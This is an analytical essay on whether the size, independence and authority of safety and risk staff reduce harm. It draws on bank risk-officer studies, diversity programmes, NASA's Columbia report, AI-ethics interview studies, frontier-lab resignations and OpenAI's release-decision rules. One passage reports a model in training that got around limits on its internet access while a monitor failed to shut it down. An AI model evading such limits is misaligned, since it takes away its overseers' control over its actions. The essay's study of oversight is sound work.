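Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, studied 72 listed American bank holding companies, the parent companies that own banks. Together these held 78% of the banking system's assets at the end of 2007. From annual reports and shareholder documents for 1994 to 2009, the two economists built an index of the strength and independence of risk management at each company. Six facts enter the index:

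- whether the bank had a chief risk officer, or an equivalent, responsible for risk across the whole company
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five highest-paid executives
- the risk officer's pay, without shares and options, as a fraction of the chief executive's
- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in banking or finance
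- whether that committee met more often than the average bank's

The list leaves out the risk department's headcount, its budget and whom the risk officer reported to. Ellul and Yerramilli combined the six facts using principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that best captures how a group of measures vary together. This meant they didn't have to choose the weights themselves.

They compared the index with tail risk, which they define as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year, or about a dozen days. Tail risk averaged 4.7% across the sample. After allowing for size, profitability, capital and other differences, they found that a bank one standard deviation higher on the index had 5.4% less tail risk the following year, or 13.2% less when they compared each bank only with itself in other years. These are relative reductions, so average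 tail risk would fall from 4.7% to about 4.4% or 4.1%.

Banks that scored higher on the index in 2005 and 2006 also had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in the crisis years of 2007 and 2008. Their tail risk was 10.6% lower for each standard deviation increase in their score. Ellul and Yerramilli advise caution about the size of the crisis estimates, partly because the estimates don't account for lasting, unmeasured differences between banks.

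Having a risk officer can't explain much of why some of the banks came through 2008 far better than others, because by then all of them had one, up from 40% in 1994. The officer's standing still varied. In 2009, fewer than half the banks had a risk officer among their five best-paid executives. The post had spread until outsiders could no longer learn anything from its existence, which is roughly what Meyer and Rowan would predict.

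Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the risk officer's power from the board's attention by replacing the index with two measures, the officer's relative pay and the quality of the risk committee. In the crisis, pay mainly predicted profits, while committee quality mainly predicted bad loans, tail risk and share returns. Over the longer period, only pay predicted lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, and neither measure clearly did in comparisons of the same bank over time. The evidence therefore supports authority in a broad sense but doesn't isolate one reform that would produce the benefit.

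### Which way the cause runs

A company that takes more risks may hire more people to control them. If so, an outsider who compares companies will find strong safety departments at the riskiest ones and may conclude that the departments don't help, or even do harm. This problem is called reverse causation, and a simple model shows how much of the departments' benefit it can hide.

Let *R* be the harm a company would cause if nobody checked its work and *S* the strength of its safety staff. Suppose each unit of *S* prevents *b* units of harm, so that the harm that occurs is *R* − *bS*. Suppose also that companies hire partly in response to risk, so that *S* = *cR* + *u*, where *u* stands for every reason for hiring that has nothing to do with risk. Someone who plots harm against safety staff across many companies will find a line with the slope

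−*b* + *c* × var(*R*) / (*c*² × var(*R*) + var(*u*)),

where var means variance, a measure of how much something differs between companies. In an invented case, each unit of staff prevents half a unit of harm (*b* = 0.5), hiring rises one for one with risk (*c* = 1), and the two variances are equal. The slope is then −0.5 + 0.5, or zero. The staff prevent a great deal of harm, and the plot shows no relation at all.

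Something like this seems to have happened in the bank data, though only in part. Ellul and Yerramilli found higher index scores at banks with less capital, larger derivatives trading operations and chief executives whose pay rewarded volatility. Over the whole period, the unadjusted correlation between the index and tail risk was not statistically significant. But banks in the upper half of the index had lower tail risk than the rest, and in the crisis years the link appeared without any adjustment. To get consistent estimates for the whole period, Ellul and Yerramilli had to adjust for the banks' other characteristics, using over a decade of accounts. Nobody has comparable accounts for AI labs, so a chart of labs that showed no relation would mean very little.

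The bias can also run the other way. A cautious bank might take few risks and also appoint a powerful risk officer, who would then get credit for the bank's existing risk culture. Ellul and Yerramilli looked for signs of this in the Russian financial crisis of 1998, which caused many banks large and unexpected losses. The banks with the worst losses had weaker risk management over the next decade. Their risk management scores also rose no faster than other banks' scores, as they should have if banks strengthen their controls in response to danger. This suggests that a bank's risk culture shapes both the risks it takes and its risk department, and that this culture changes slowly.

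To deal with these problems, Ellul and Yerramilli used each bank's index from the year before the losses. They compared each bank with itself over time, which removed the effect of anything that stayed constant, such as a long-standing culture. In another test they controlled for tail risk in the two previous years, in case past losses had driven both the index and later risk. They also used the average rise in the index between 1998 and 2000 among other banks of similar size, as something that would change a bank's risk management without otherwise affecting its losses. The reasoning is that banks follow their peers, but a peer's decision to promote its risk officer in 1999 shouldn't affect a bank's own losses in 2008 in any other way.

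The relation held in all of these tests. The last test may be weaker than it looks, because Congress relaxed the rules on banks' activities in 1999. If the change affected large banks differently from small ones, banks of similar size had its effects in common as well as their risk management. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude only that changing attitudes to risk can't be the entire explanation. They think both channels matter in practice and are very hard to separate.

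This uncertainty matters less to someone judging a company from outside. If cautious companies tend to have powerful safety staff, then such staff are a useful sign of caution, even if they prevent little themselves. The uncertainty matters much more to a regulator who wants to make a reckless company safer by ordering it to appoint a risk officer, because the order will work only if the officer reduces risk.

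### When the law required a risk officer

The Dodd-Frank Act, which Congress passed after the 2008 financial crisis, required banks above certain sizes to have a risk committee on the board and a chief risk officer. Banks just below the thresholds were exempt but should otherwise have been much like banks just above them, so the law created something close to an experiment.

Balasubramanyan, Daniel and colleagues (2019), in *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Functions on Bank Risk*, found that neither the risk committee nor the chief risk officer had a causal effect on risk at banks near the law's asset thresholds. Risk fell after the law passed, but the new committees and officers don't appear to have been the reason.

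This result doesn't necessarily contradict Ellul and Yerramilli's findings, because their index mostly measures how much standing a risk officer has, while the law made banks create the post. A bank that appoints a risk officer because it must can pay the officer modestly and keep the officer away from important decisions. The result also fits the possibility that strong risk management, as the index measures it, mostly reflects a bank's existing caution. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and it covers only banks close to the thresholds, which may differ from the giant banks at the centre of the crisis. Still, it is the best available test of what happens when a company acquires a safety post it didn't choose to have, and it found no measurable effect.

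*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Pernell, Jung and Dobbin, 2017) found that many banks appointed chief risk officers around the turn of the century, and that their holdings of new, complex and untested derivatives then soared. According to the University of Toronto, where Pernell holds a research chair, the appointments increased the kind of behaviour that contributed to the crash.

Pernell, Jung and Dobbin propose two reasons. First, the new officers brought a professional aim of getting the highest return for a given amount of risk, and the derivatives looked attractive by that standard. The second reason is moral licensing: people who have done something visibly responsible tend to allow themselves more latitude afterwards. A trader who knows that somebody else is in charge of risk may worry about it less.

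The same correlation thus has two opposite explanations. Ellul and Yerramilli found that banks with large derivatives operations had stronger risk management, and they interpreted this as banks responding to danger. Pernell, Jung and Dobbin would say that having a risk officer led banks to hold more derivatives. Both could happen at once. Ellul (2015) adds in *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance* that strong risk management restrains extreme losses when the business model and culture are compatible with it, and this condition might explain some of the disagreement.

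The first of the two reasons has a parallel in AI. A safety researcher who develops a better way to control a model also makes it easier to justify releasing a more dangerous one. Whether the public ends up safer depends on how much of the improvement the company uses to justify extra capability, and a count of safety researchers doesn't measure that.

### The board or the chief executive

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, studied whom banks' risk officers report to. They compared banks' governance in 2006 with their share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The full sample has 372 banks, but only 85, mostly large ones, disclosed enough to establish the reporting line.

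Shareholders in the average bank among those 85 lost 26%. With other characteristics held equal, banks whose risk officer reported to the board of directors did about 24 percentage points better than the remaining banks. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. The results were similar when Aebi and colleagues used return on equity instead of share returns, and when they allowed for each bank's 1998 performance.

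By contrast, whether the risk officer sat on the bank's executive board did not predict returns in either sample. The figures in the paper imply that all six risk officers who reported to the chief executive had such a seat, as did five of the seven who reported to the board. An outsider who knew only that the officer had a seat would have missed the difference in reporting lines, which was associated with returns. On this evidence, the officer's independence predicted returns, but rank without independence did not.

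Some risk committees also seem to have been worse than none. Aebi and colleagues found that banks with a committee had lower returns after controlling for the number of meetings, and that each additional meeting was associated with higher returns. Dividing one estimate by the other suggests that banks with a committee matched those without one at six or seven meetings a year. The average committee met about four times. Both estimates are imprecise, so the break-even point is uncertain, but a committee that seldom meets may well be ceremonial.

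The reporting-line result is tentative. Only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. The main estimates therefore rest on 13 banks, in a calculation with 16 explanatory variables, so two or three unusual banks could have produced much of the effect. Aebi and colleagues also say they found no valid way to correct for hidden differences between banks. A bank whose risk officer reports to the board instead of the chief executive is probably unusual in other respects.

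The finding has a plausible mechanism, though. The chief executive is usually responsible for growth, and a risk officer whose pay and career depend on the chief executive has a reason to keep quiet about risks that growth requires. Aebi and colleagues add that a more independent risk officer may reduce profits in normal times. Banks that did well in the 18 months before 2007 tended to do badly in the crisis, at least in the larger sample. A company that gives its safety staff independence pays for it every year but may not see the benefit for a decade.

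### Responsibility among employers

The longest record comes from American workplaces. In *Best Practices or Best Guesses*, Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly (2006) compared seven kinds of diversity programme at 708 private workplaces between 1971 and 2002. They interviewed personnel managers about when each programme began and ended, then matched the answers to the annual figures on race and sex that employers must send to the federal government. They had a median of 25 years of data per workplace, so they could compare each workplace before and after it adopted a programme.

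The table gives the estimated change in the odds that a manager belonged to each group. The odds are the share of managers in the group divided by the share outside it. A dash means the estimate was not statistically significant.

| Programme | White women | Black women | Black men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Affirmative action plan | +9% | – | +4% |
| Diversity committee | +19% | +27% | +12% |
| Full-time diversity staff | +11% | +13% | +14% |
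| Diversity training for managers | – | −7% | – |
| Diversity in managers' evaluations | +6% | – | −8% |
| Networking programmes | +8% | – | −9% |
| Mentoring programmes | – | +24% | – |

Kalev and colleagues found that the plan, the committee and the full-time staff, which all make some person or group responsible for results, had the broadest effects. Training and evaluation, which try to change how individual managers behave, were the least effective. The less effective programmes worked better where somebody was responsible for results. For instance, mentoring helped black women more there, and training helped white women.

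The gains were small in absolute terms. Full-time diversity staff raised black women's share of management from 1.4% to 1.6%, and white women's from 15.7% to 17.1%, in the average workplace that hired them. The federal figures also group almost all managers above first-line supervisors together, so the gains may have come mostly at the lowest levels of management.

Kalev and colleagues recorded only whether a company had diversity staff, not how many, so their data can't show whether having 20 diversity managers worked better than having one. They also estimated the effect of diversity committees, which add few if any full-time staff because their members usually come from different departments and levels and have other jobs. The estimated effect of committees was larger than that of full-time staff for white women and black women, and only slightly smaller for black men. A company with a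 committee could therefore have made more progress than one with a diversity department, even though a count of diversity staff would have ranked it lower.

Employers choose their programmes, so reverse causation is a threat here too. A lawsuit might lead a company to hire a diversity manager and promote more women in the same year. To catch hidden events of this kind, Kalev and colleagues added markers for the two or three years before each programme began, and the results barely changed. The results were also similar when they analysed only workplaces that eventually adopted a given programme. These checks make the findings more persuasive than a comparison of companies with and without diversity staff, but they can't rule out the possibility that a new chief executive brought in both a programme and a different attitude.

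These results are in some tension with Edelman's account of equal opportunity offices as symbols that courts came to accept. Both can be right if offices vary. Many employers may have created an office for legal protection, and the average office may still have done a little good.

### Thirty thousand people at Citigroup

None of this tests size directly, and neither do the figures that companies collect about compliance teams. SCCE's *2025 Cross Industry Compliance Staff and Budget Benchmarking and Guidance Survey* (2025), from a professional society for compliance officers, relates team size and budget to characteristics such as a company's revenue and workforce. A compliance officer can use it to argue that a team is smaller than those at similar companies. But it doesn't relate team size to misconduct, so it can't show whether hiring up to the average would reduce misconduct.

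Citigroup's history suggests that a large compliance staff can still fall short. In 2014 the bank said that nearly 30,000 of its employees would be working on regulation and compliance by the end of the year, about a third more than three years earlier. That was roughly one employee in eight, compared with 3.4% for safety staff in the March 2026 count of AI labs.

In October 2020 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, fined Citigroup's main bank $400 million for long-standing failures in risk management, data governance and internal controls. It also required the bank to get the regulator's approval before any significant acquisition. The Federal Reserve issued a separate order. In July 2024 the two regulators fined Citigroup a further $136 million for making too little progress.

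Adding reviewers improves detection only if they are likely to make different mistakes. In August 2020 Citibank meant to send an interest payment to lenders of the cosmetics company Revlon, but instead sent them about $900 million of its own money. According to court records, three people had approved the transaction. All three had misunderstood the same setting in the bank's software, so the second and third checks added almost nothing to the first.

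Citigroup shows that a company can have a very large control staff and still not have its risks under control. The staff may still have helped. The bank operated in about a hundred countries on computer systems inherited from many mergers, and it might have done worse with fewer than its 10,000 compliance staff. Regulators had also criticized the bank before 2014, so part of the hiring was a response to known weaknesses, which is another example of reverse causation.

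### Safety staff who depended on the programme

The space shuttle *Columbia* broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing its seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had hit the left wing during launch. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers asked for images of the wing, but managers did not pursue their requests.

In its report that August, the Columbia Accident Investigation Board blamed NASA's organization as much as the foam. NASA had safety staff at its headquarters, at its centres and within the shuttle programme. Much of their funding came from the programme they were supposed to check, and the safety office at headquarters had no direct authority over them. The board found that safety staff attended the meetings about the foam strike but were passive, and that they did not give the worried engineers another route to senior managers.

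After the loss of the shuttle *Challenger* in 1986, a presidential commission called for a safety office independent of the shuttle programme, and NASA created one at headquarters. The Columbia board later concluded that this arrangement still lacked real independence. It recommended that headquarters take direct charge of the programme's safety staff, with its own funds, and that NASA set up a separate technical authority with power over safety requirements and waivers but no responsibility for schedule or cost.

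The board attributed the failure to a lack of independence and authority. A shortage of people may also have contributed, since NASA had cut the shuttle workforce heavily during the 1990s. The board judged the organization knowing that the shuttle had broken up, and investigators with that knowledge will find fault with arrangements that had seemed adequate through dozens of successful flights. The board's conclusion carries more weight because it agrees with what Aebi and colleagues found in a different industry by a different method.

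### Carrying the evidence over to AI labs

The methods that made the bank results credible would work badly on AI labs, even with good data. Comparing a company with itself over time removes only the factors that stay constant, and a lab's models become more capable in the same years as its safety team grows. Incidents could rise while the team was preventing more of them each year, which would make the team look less effective than it is. The opposite bias is also likely, because many researchers who worry about AI will choose the lab they think most careful, and a large team would then be partly a result of the lab's caution. Nobody knows which bias is larger, so the overall error could go in either direction.

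Differences in regulation are even harder to allow for. When a bank's risk officer loses an argument, both the officer and the chief executive know that government examiners may later ask about it. Some of the influence that seems to come from the officer's rank may therefore come from the examiners. Kalev and colleagues found a similar pattern among employers. Signing a federal contract, which made a company subject to affirmative action rules, did not by itself increase diversity in management. After the government reviewed a company's compliance, however, the odds of being in management rose by about 8% for both white women and black men.

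However, outside pressure doesn't always strengthen internal staff. In the same data, full-time diversity staff had a smaller effect on the number of black managers at federal contractors than at other companies, perhaps because contractors were already under some obligation to act. Internal staff may therefore matter most where there is no outside oversight. Oversight of AI labs is newer and far less settled than oversight of banks. One could argue from the contractor data that labs' safety staff matter more than banks' compliance staff, or from the compliance reviews that they are weaker. The second seems more likely when a release is worth a lot of money, but the evidence is limited.

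Every listed bank has a share price on every trading day, so Ellul and Yerramilli could measure each bank's tail risk every year without waiting for one to collapse. Serious AI failures may be too rare to provide comparable data. Suppose a typical lab has one every 20 years on average. Five labs would then average 1.25 failures between them in five years, with a 29% chance of none. If better safety teams halved the risk at every lab, the chance of none would rise to 54%. Five years without a serious failure would therefore be very weak evidence that the teams had worked.

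Share prices also measure harm to the bank's owners. The board of directors represents them, so it makes sense that a risk officer who reported to the board protected their money better than one who reported to the chief executive. The worst harms from an AI model would fall mainly on people who own no shares in the company. Reporting to the board helps those people only if the directors have a duty, or at least a strong wish, to protect the public at the shareholders' expense. The banking evidence can't show how directors behave when those interests conflict.

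The negative findings apply more readily to AI labs than the positive ones. If appointing a risk officer made no measurable difference to banks that had examiners, daily prices and centuries of experience with bad loans, there is little reason to think that appointing a head of safety will by itself make a difference to an AI lab. The evidence that authority and independence help is weaker, but it comes from several industries, and some of the measures it uses are easy to check. Ellul and Yerramilli, for example, measured a risk officer's standing using the executive pay that American rules require listed companies to publish. Anthropic is now a listed company, so outsiders should soon be able to see whether anyone responsible for safety is among its best-paid executives.

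## What safety and ethics staff say about their own influence

The economists who studied bank risk officers could link an officer's rank to losses years later, but they didn't observe officers trying to change traders' minds. For AI companies, nobody has good data linking safety staff to results, though several researchers have asked staff what happens when they find a fault and want someone to fix it.

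### Three interview studies

For *Owning Ethics* (2019), Metcalf, Moss and boyd drew on their fieldwork in the industry and on interviews with 17 people at technology companies with more than 1,000 employees. Most interviewees led teams and had ethics somewhere in their job description, and a few had taken it up as a personal mission. Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their jobs existed, as Meyer and Rowan's theory would predict.

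Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and interviewed 25, four of whom worked in machine learning but not on ethics. They also spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars in 2022. Many people refused an interview because of confidentiality agreements or advice from their company's lawyers.

The most detailed of the three is *Minimum Viable Ethics*, by Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024). Between February and July 2023, they interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at eight American companies or had done so in the previous three years. They left out pure researchers, legal staff and policy staff because they wanted to know whether ethics work changed products.

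Almost everyone in these studies did ethics review or related work, often on fairness or harmful content, rather than testing whether advanced models could help with biological weapons. But they shared one important constraint with a frontier lab's safety staff, which is that someone else owned the product and had a launch date to meet.

### Between finding a fault and fixing it

Ali and colleagues heard that engineers and product managers were rarely openly hostile. They were mostly agreeable and often said they would like to help. But product teams tended to consult ethics staff after they had trained a model and shortly before they released it, when a serious change would mean missing the release date. One former employee recalled pressure to release the product but no antagonism.

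Staff adapt to this. An engineer told Ahlawat and colleagues that most product teams thought about responsible AI at the very end, so the engineer focused on fixes a team could still make then and spent less time recommending deeper ones, such as collecting new data. This is sensible, but it makes influence harder to measure. If staff stop recommending changes that product teams would reject, the teams will accept a larger share of their recommendations, and a company could cite that share as proof that it listens to them.

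Ahlawat and colleagues found that ethics staff had much more control over identifying and measuring problems than over getting them fixed. Measuring a problem disrupts the product team's work little, but a fix may remove a feature or delay a launch, and the product team decides whether to make it. In the earlier arithmetic, these staff could raise *d*, the chance of detecting a problem, but had little influence over *f*, the chance of fixing it in time. Two interviewees who had worked on generative AI said that people inside the company already knew about some of the faults that dominated the news after a release, but the company had not prioritized fixing them.

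An applied scientist said their team was given three months before one major product launch and told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company had well-defined ethics guidelines and release procedures, so an outsider who checked for those would have rated it well.

Another obstacle was that companies judge product teams by revenue, users and time spent on the product, and ethics staff had to argue in the same terms. An intern in the study by Ali and colleagues had to find evidence that the company would lose more money by leaving a harmful feature alone than by restricting it. He saw no evidence that strong during the internship, and without it the company carried on as before. He also had three bosses in three months. Metcalf and colleagues noticed that meetings of ethics staff nearly always turned to how to get some measure of ethics into employees'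 annual reviews, where it would affect pay and promotion.

Only one interviewee spoke directly about team size, and he was not on an ethics team. A director at a large company told Ali and colleagues that he had never needed to consult its fairness team, and that small teams couldn't keep auditing all of a company's products. That was a fair point about workload, but a team ten times the size would not have helped much if he never consulted it. He also said that ethical problems rarely surfaced at his company, though academics had repeatedly criticized it for racial bias in its algorithms. Ali and colleagues also wrote to ten product managers they knew at big technology firms. Only one of the six who replied had heard of a responsible-AI team at their company.

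### The personal cost of objecting

When safety staff have no power to require a change, someone has to object in person, often to more senior people. An interviewee whom Ali and colleagues call Dave had started the AI ethics work at his previous company. He left because he expected to be the one who noticed a serious problem close to a launch and had to become a whistleblower without protection. He said the people who have to tell a team to pull a product are often too junior for that decision.

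Other interviewees described similar worries, and several thought the risk was greater for women and members of ethnic minorities. Many mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose 2020 departure from Google made headlines. Four of the 25 would not let the researchers record them. Reviews and promotions added to the pressure, since engineers who delayed a launch over an ethical concern usually had nothing to show for it, unlike those who met the launch date.

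A dispute at OpenAI in October 2026 shows how hard such cases are to judge from outside. According to *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, the company parted with three safety researchers and said they had broken its rules on access to sensitive information. Joshua Achiam, who had been OpenAI's chief futurist until July, agreed that safety researchers shouldn't have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets. But he objected that the company had not said what kind of information was involved, which mattered a great deal in judging whether such a severe step was justified.

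OpenAI may have enforced a reasonable rule, and the public record doesn't show that the three lost their jobs for raising concerns. But colleagues who don't know what the three did may become more careful about what they share, even with people who ought to hear it.

### How small teams gain influence

Ahlawat and colleagues also describe several ways in which staff with little formal power got products changed. The most relevant to headcount is building tools that other people use. An ethics team would write a test for one product, show that it worked, and then build it into the system that engineers across the company used to compare versions of their products. Engineers would then see a fairness score beside the usual business figures, even with nobody from the ethics team present. A team of five that succeeds at this may affect more releases than a team of fifty that reviews products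 one at a time.

Building a measure into a company's testing system doesn't always give a team influence. One interviewee, whose team had done this with its fairness measure, said that getting people to act on it was a separate challenge.

Allies were the other main resource. Ethics staff often had no right to know what product teams were planning, so they found out by making friends. Some told Ali and colleagues that they worked out which member of a product team the others listened to. Another avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered to help make a better product. If a team of ten spends half its week finding out what is about to launch and who might be sympathetic, it has only as much time for testing as a team of five. A formal requirement to consult the team would free that time without new hires.

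Ahlawat and colleagues describe ethics reviews at some companies that were optional at first, with staff going from team to team asking people to take part, and became compulsory once senior managers backed them. At companies with established reviews, some senior managers read the documents closely, asked how teams had chosen their tests and questioned results that looked selective. Product teams that expected a review also had to think about possible harms earlier.

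Legal requirements gave staff the most influence. One interviewee said that if a single company lawyer called a change a legal requirement, it would go ahead despite any disagreement among executives. Public crises had a similar but temporary effect. During elections or unrest, ethics staff could impose fixes that product teams would otherwise have resisted, and at least one emergency measure became a lasting project.

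But staff who win arguments by citing regulation end up working on whatever regulators have noticed, which is why the study is called *Minimum Viable Ethics*. One interviewee had worked on transparency until the team turned to legal compliance, which they felt now served the company instead of its users. Another, who worked mainly on fairness, said it was virtually impossible to get work done if it addressed no near-term legal risk and made the product do worse. Work on a new danger from an advanced model could easily fit that description.

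One of Metcalf and colleagues' interviewees thought that the absence of regulation made ethics work easier to organize, presumably because lawyers had not yet taken it over. But another said that when nothing compels people to follow a process, they skip it if they see it as an obstacle with no value.

### Accounts from the frontier labs

On 3 October 2026 *The Atlantic* published an essay by David Robinson, who had just resigned after three and a half years at OpenAI. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI safety employee quits* (2026) reports that he had helped draft the company's safety framework and overseen the safety reports for 12 frontier model launches. He wrote that OpenAI "sprints from one launch to the next" and was not taking the care he thought necessary.

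He mainly criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, watching for problems and improving the safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as saying that this approach "guarantees periodic failures", and that the failures grow as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to run more like nuclear plants and busy airports, with several layers of protection, so that one person's mistake could not cause a disaster. He also wanted a better science of alignment before anyone built much stronger models. As far as he knew, he had never met a colleague at OpenAI with practical experience of keeping aircraft, reactors or the financial system safe.

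Robinson's complaint differs from those in the interview studies because he does seem to have been consulted. He held a recognized post, and his team's reports came out with the models. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, another Chinese account of the essay, he wrote that staff were so busy sprinting that they seldom had a chance to consider major changes, and concluded that the push for safety had to come from outside the company. This sounds less like a broken promise than like means-ends decoupling, where an organization carries out its policies but they don't achieve their purpose.

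An OpenAI spokesperson replied that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". This doesn't contradict Robinson, since a company can hold back some models and rush others. The answer would be stronger if the spokesperson had named the models and said who asked for the delay.

Some of Robinson's evidence doesn't depend on trusting him. He cited an incident that OpenAI itself had reported, in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff but didn't shut the model down as it was designed to, and somebody stopped the training by hand two and a half hours later. His description of the working culture is harder to check, and although he was well placed to observe it, he saw the company from only one job.

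Many readers attacked his motives instead. 凤凰网 reports that some wanted anyone who resigned on grounds of conscience to disclose how many shares they held and had sold, while others replied that in America people without money don't dare to speak. The demand for disclosure is reasonable, but a person's wealth doesn't determine whether their account of a failed shutdown is true. The reply also suggests that the public could get a skewed picture even from honest critics. If only people who can afford a quarrel with their employer speak out, the public will hear mostly from senior and early employees and hardly at all from junior testers.

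Other departures are weaker evidence about influence. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned in February 2026. Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) quotes his letter on "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he did not specify why he was leaving. Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI the same week, citing reservations about its advertising plans and ChatGPT's potential to manipulate users. Her disagreement was over business strategy and doesn't show what happened to any safety team's advice. Tech Brew (2026) noted that turnover at big technology firms isn't unusual, but saw an ethical problem behind so many prominent exits in a short time.

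Employees who stay sometimes agree with those who leave. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and published a warning about the dangers of AI, two current employees publicly supported him, according to Fortune (2026). A 2025 article in *The Atlantic* drew on interviews with more than 90 current and former OpenAI employees, including executives. As summarized in Slashdot's *Is the Altruistic OpenAI Gone?*, it describes Sam Altman as seemingly trying to bypass safety processes to move faster, shortly before the board briefly removed him as chief executive in 2023. The concern about haste therefore extends beyond a few disappointed former employees, though the journalist's interviewees were not a random sample.

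### What the accounts can establish

The interviews give good evidence of how advice gets lost. Three groups of researchers spoke to different kinds of staff over several years, and all heard about launch dates, a lack of authority and dependence on goodwill. The director who had never called the fairness team described much the same arrangement but saw nothing wrong with it. The agreement is slightly weaker evidence than it seems, because Ahlawat and colleagues built on the work of Ali and colleagues, and both groups used the theory of decoupling to interpret what they heard.

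It is less clear how well the findings apply to frontier labs today. Their published frameworks now call for tests before a release, so their safety staff should find it easier to be heard than a fairness team did in 2022. But the labs compete harder than most of the companies in the studies did, and Robinson's essay suggests that having a role in the release process doesn't remove the pressure to launch on time.

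Staff may also misjudge their own influence. Ahlawat and colleagues report, citing 12 of their 26 interviewees, that ethics staff often had little insight into how product teams reached their final decisions. Someone in that position may think a warning was ignored when it led to a quiet change, or take credit for a delay that had another cause. Insiders can also grow used to danger. Metcalf and colleagues cite Diane Vaughan's finding that NASA's engineers and managers followed their procedures responsibly and still came to accept repeated warning signs before the *Challenger* disaster. A month before it, many of them would probably have told an interviewer that the process worked.

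None of the three studies measured whether products became safer, and none can be used to estimate how often companies ignore advice. If only one ethics employee in ten had ever seen a manager overrule a serious warning, a researcher who interviewed 26 of them at random would still have a 94% chance of meeting at least one who had. The studies' samples weren't random, because the researchers found people through LinkedIn, personal contacts and recommendations from earlier interviewees. Ahlawat and colleagues also chose their questions to suit each person's work, so the 14 interviewees who aren't cited on final decisions may never have been asked about them.

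Metcalf and colleagues note that companies rarely talk about products they chose not to launch, so outsiders are also more likely to hear bad news than good.

Resignation essays are an even worse guide to frequency. Two hypothetical labs might each have 200 safety staff, with 20 at the first and 100 at the second who feel that managers regularly ignore them. If one in ten of these frustrated employees eventually publishes an account, and one in a thousand contented employees does, about 92% of the accounts from the first lab will be critical, and about 99% from the second. The number of critical essays would be more informative, with about two from the first lab and ten from the second, but only if staff at both labs were equally free to write. If confidentiality agreements or unsold shares reduced the second lab's rate to one frustrated employee in fifty, each lab would produce about two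 critical essays.

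## Who can stop a release

Most of the ethics staff in the interview studies could find faults but had no power to make anyone fix them. Several AI labs now publish documents about who decides on a release, so outsiders can check whether a lab's safety staff are in the same position. These documents need careful reading because they can mention a safety body many times without giving it the power to stop a release.

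OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (version 2, 15 April 2025), for example, describes a Safety Advisory Group that reviews the test results and safeguards for each major model. The group determines whether the model has reached a dangerous level of capability and whether the safeguards are adequate, but it sends these determinations to "OpenAI Leadership" as recommendations. An appendix defines this leadership as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. That person makes "all final decisions", including whether to accept any remaining risk.

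The quickest way to find out who has power over a release is to look at the verbs in a lab's release policy. People who "approve", "halt" or "reverse" a release can change what happens, while people who "advise", "review" or have "visibility" can only give an opinion. How much power the first group has also depends on who appoints them, what standard they apply, what happens if they do nothing, and who can rewrite the rules. The power to approve releases is much weaker if the chief executive controls all of these.

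### Five rights over a release

The decision rights a safety team can hold form a rough ladder: information, consultation, sign-off, veto and appeal.

A team that only has a right to be informed hears about a release before the public does. It can use that time to write filters, brief the staff who look for abusive accounts and tell product managers its concerns. A large team will prepare better than a small one, but even a team of 500 may learn the launch date only after executives have promised it to customers.

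If the team has a right to consultation, managers must hear its view before they decide whether to release a model. A larger team can back its warnings with more testing, which makes them harder to dismiss, but managers can still overrule the team and may not have to explain why.

Under a sign-off rule, a release can't go ahead until a named person or team approves it. If they refuse, a manager who still wants to launch has to find someone senior enough to overrule them, which will usually leave a record. Three people with the power to refuse can delay a launch that 300 advisers could only object to. But they can't delay it for long if the chief executive disagrees, and if they have fifty releases to approve, they will end up signing off on some without reading the documents.

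A veto is a refusal that nobody in management can overrule, so its holders can stop a launch the chief executive wants. But they can't object to a danger they never tested for, so giving a veto to a very small team may do little good. If the chief executive appoints the veto holders, the chief executive can also replace them.

A right of appeal lets a team that has lost the argument take it to a board that is independent of management and can reverse the decision. I have put — 

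a head of safety might tell the directors — my objections in writing, and the chief executive is going ahead anyway. This right comes last on the ladder because it still works when management controls the appointments, but a team can have it without having a veto. It is only as good as the directors, who need time to understand the evidence and a way to get it without going through the executive who made the decision.

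### OpenAI's advisers and its board committee

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group has only a weak right to be consulted. OpenAI states that its leadership can also decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Without such a clause, a panel of busy people could block an urgent release by failing to meet. But a deadline would have solved that problem, and the clause as written also applies when the group is ready to meet and likely to object. The leadership appoints the group's chair and members, who serve for one year at a time.

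OpenAI doesn't seem to have a staff body stronger than its advisory group. In Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly*, a report on an earlier reorganization, a spokesperson says the company had put "all governance" of safety under that group.

The board's Safety and Security Committee has much more power. OpenAI (2025) said in February that the committee could delay a release until the company had resolved any safety concerns. In October 2025, OpenAI turned its business into a public benefit corporation controlled by its original nonprofit, under conditions set by the attorneys general of California and Delaware. Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated 27 October, the committee belongs to the nonprofit and can require safeguards "up to and including halting the release of models or AI systems", even when OpenAI's own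 risk thresholds would permit the release.

Two other terms of the agreement strengthen that veto. When directors decide on safety and security, they must consider only OpenAI's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. The nonprofit must also notify California's attorney general before any material change to the committee's authority. By contrast, OpenAI's leadership can rewrite the *Preparedness Framework* after hearing the advisory group's recommendation.

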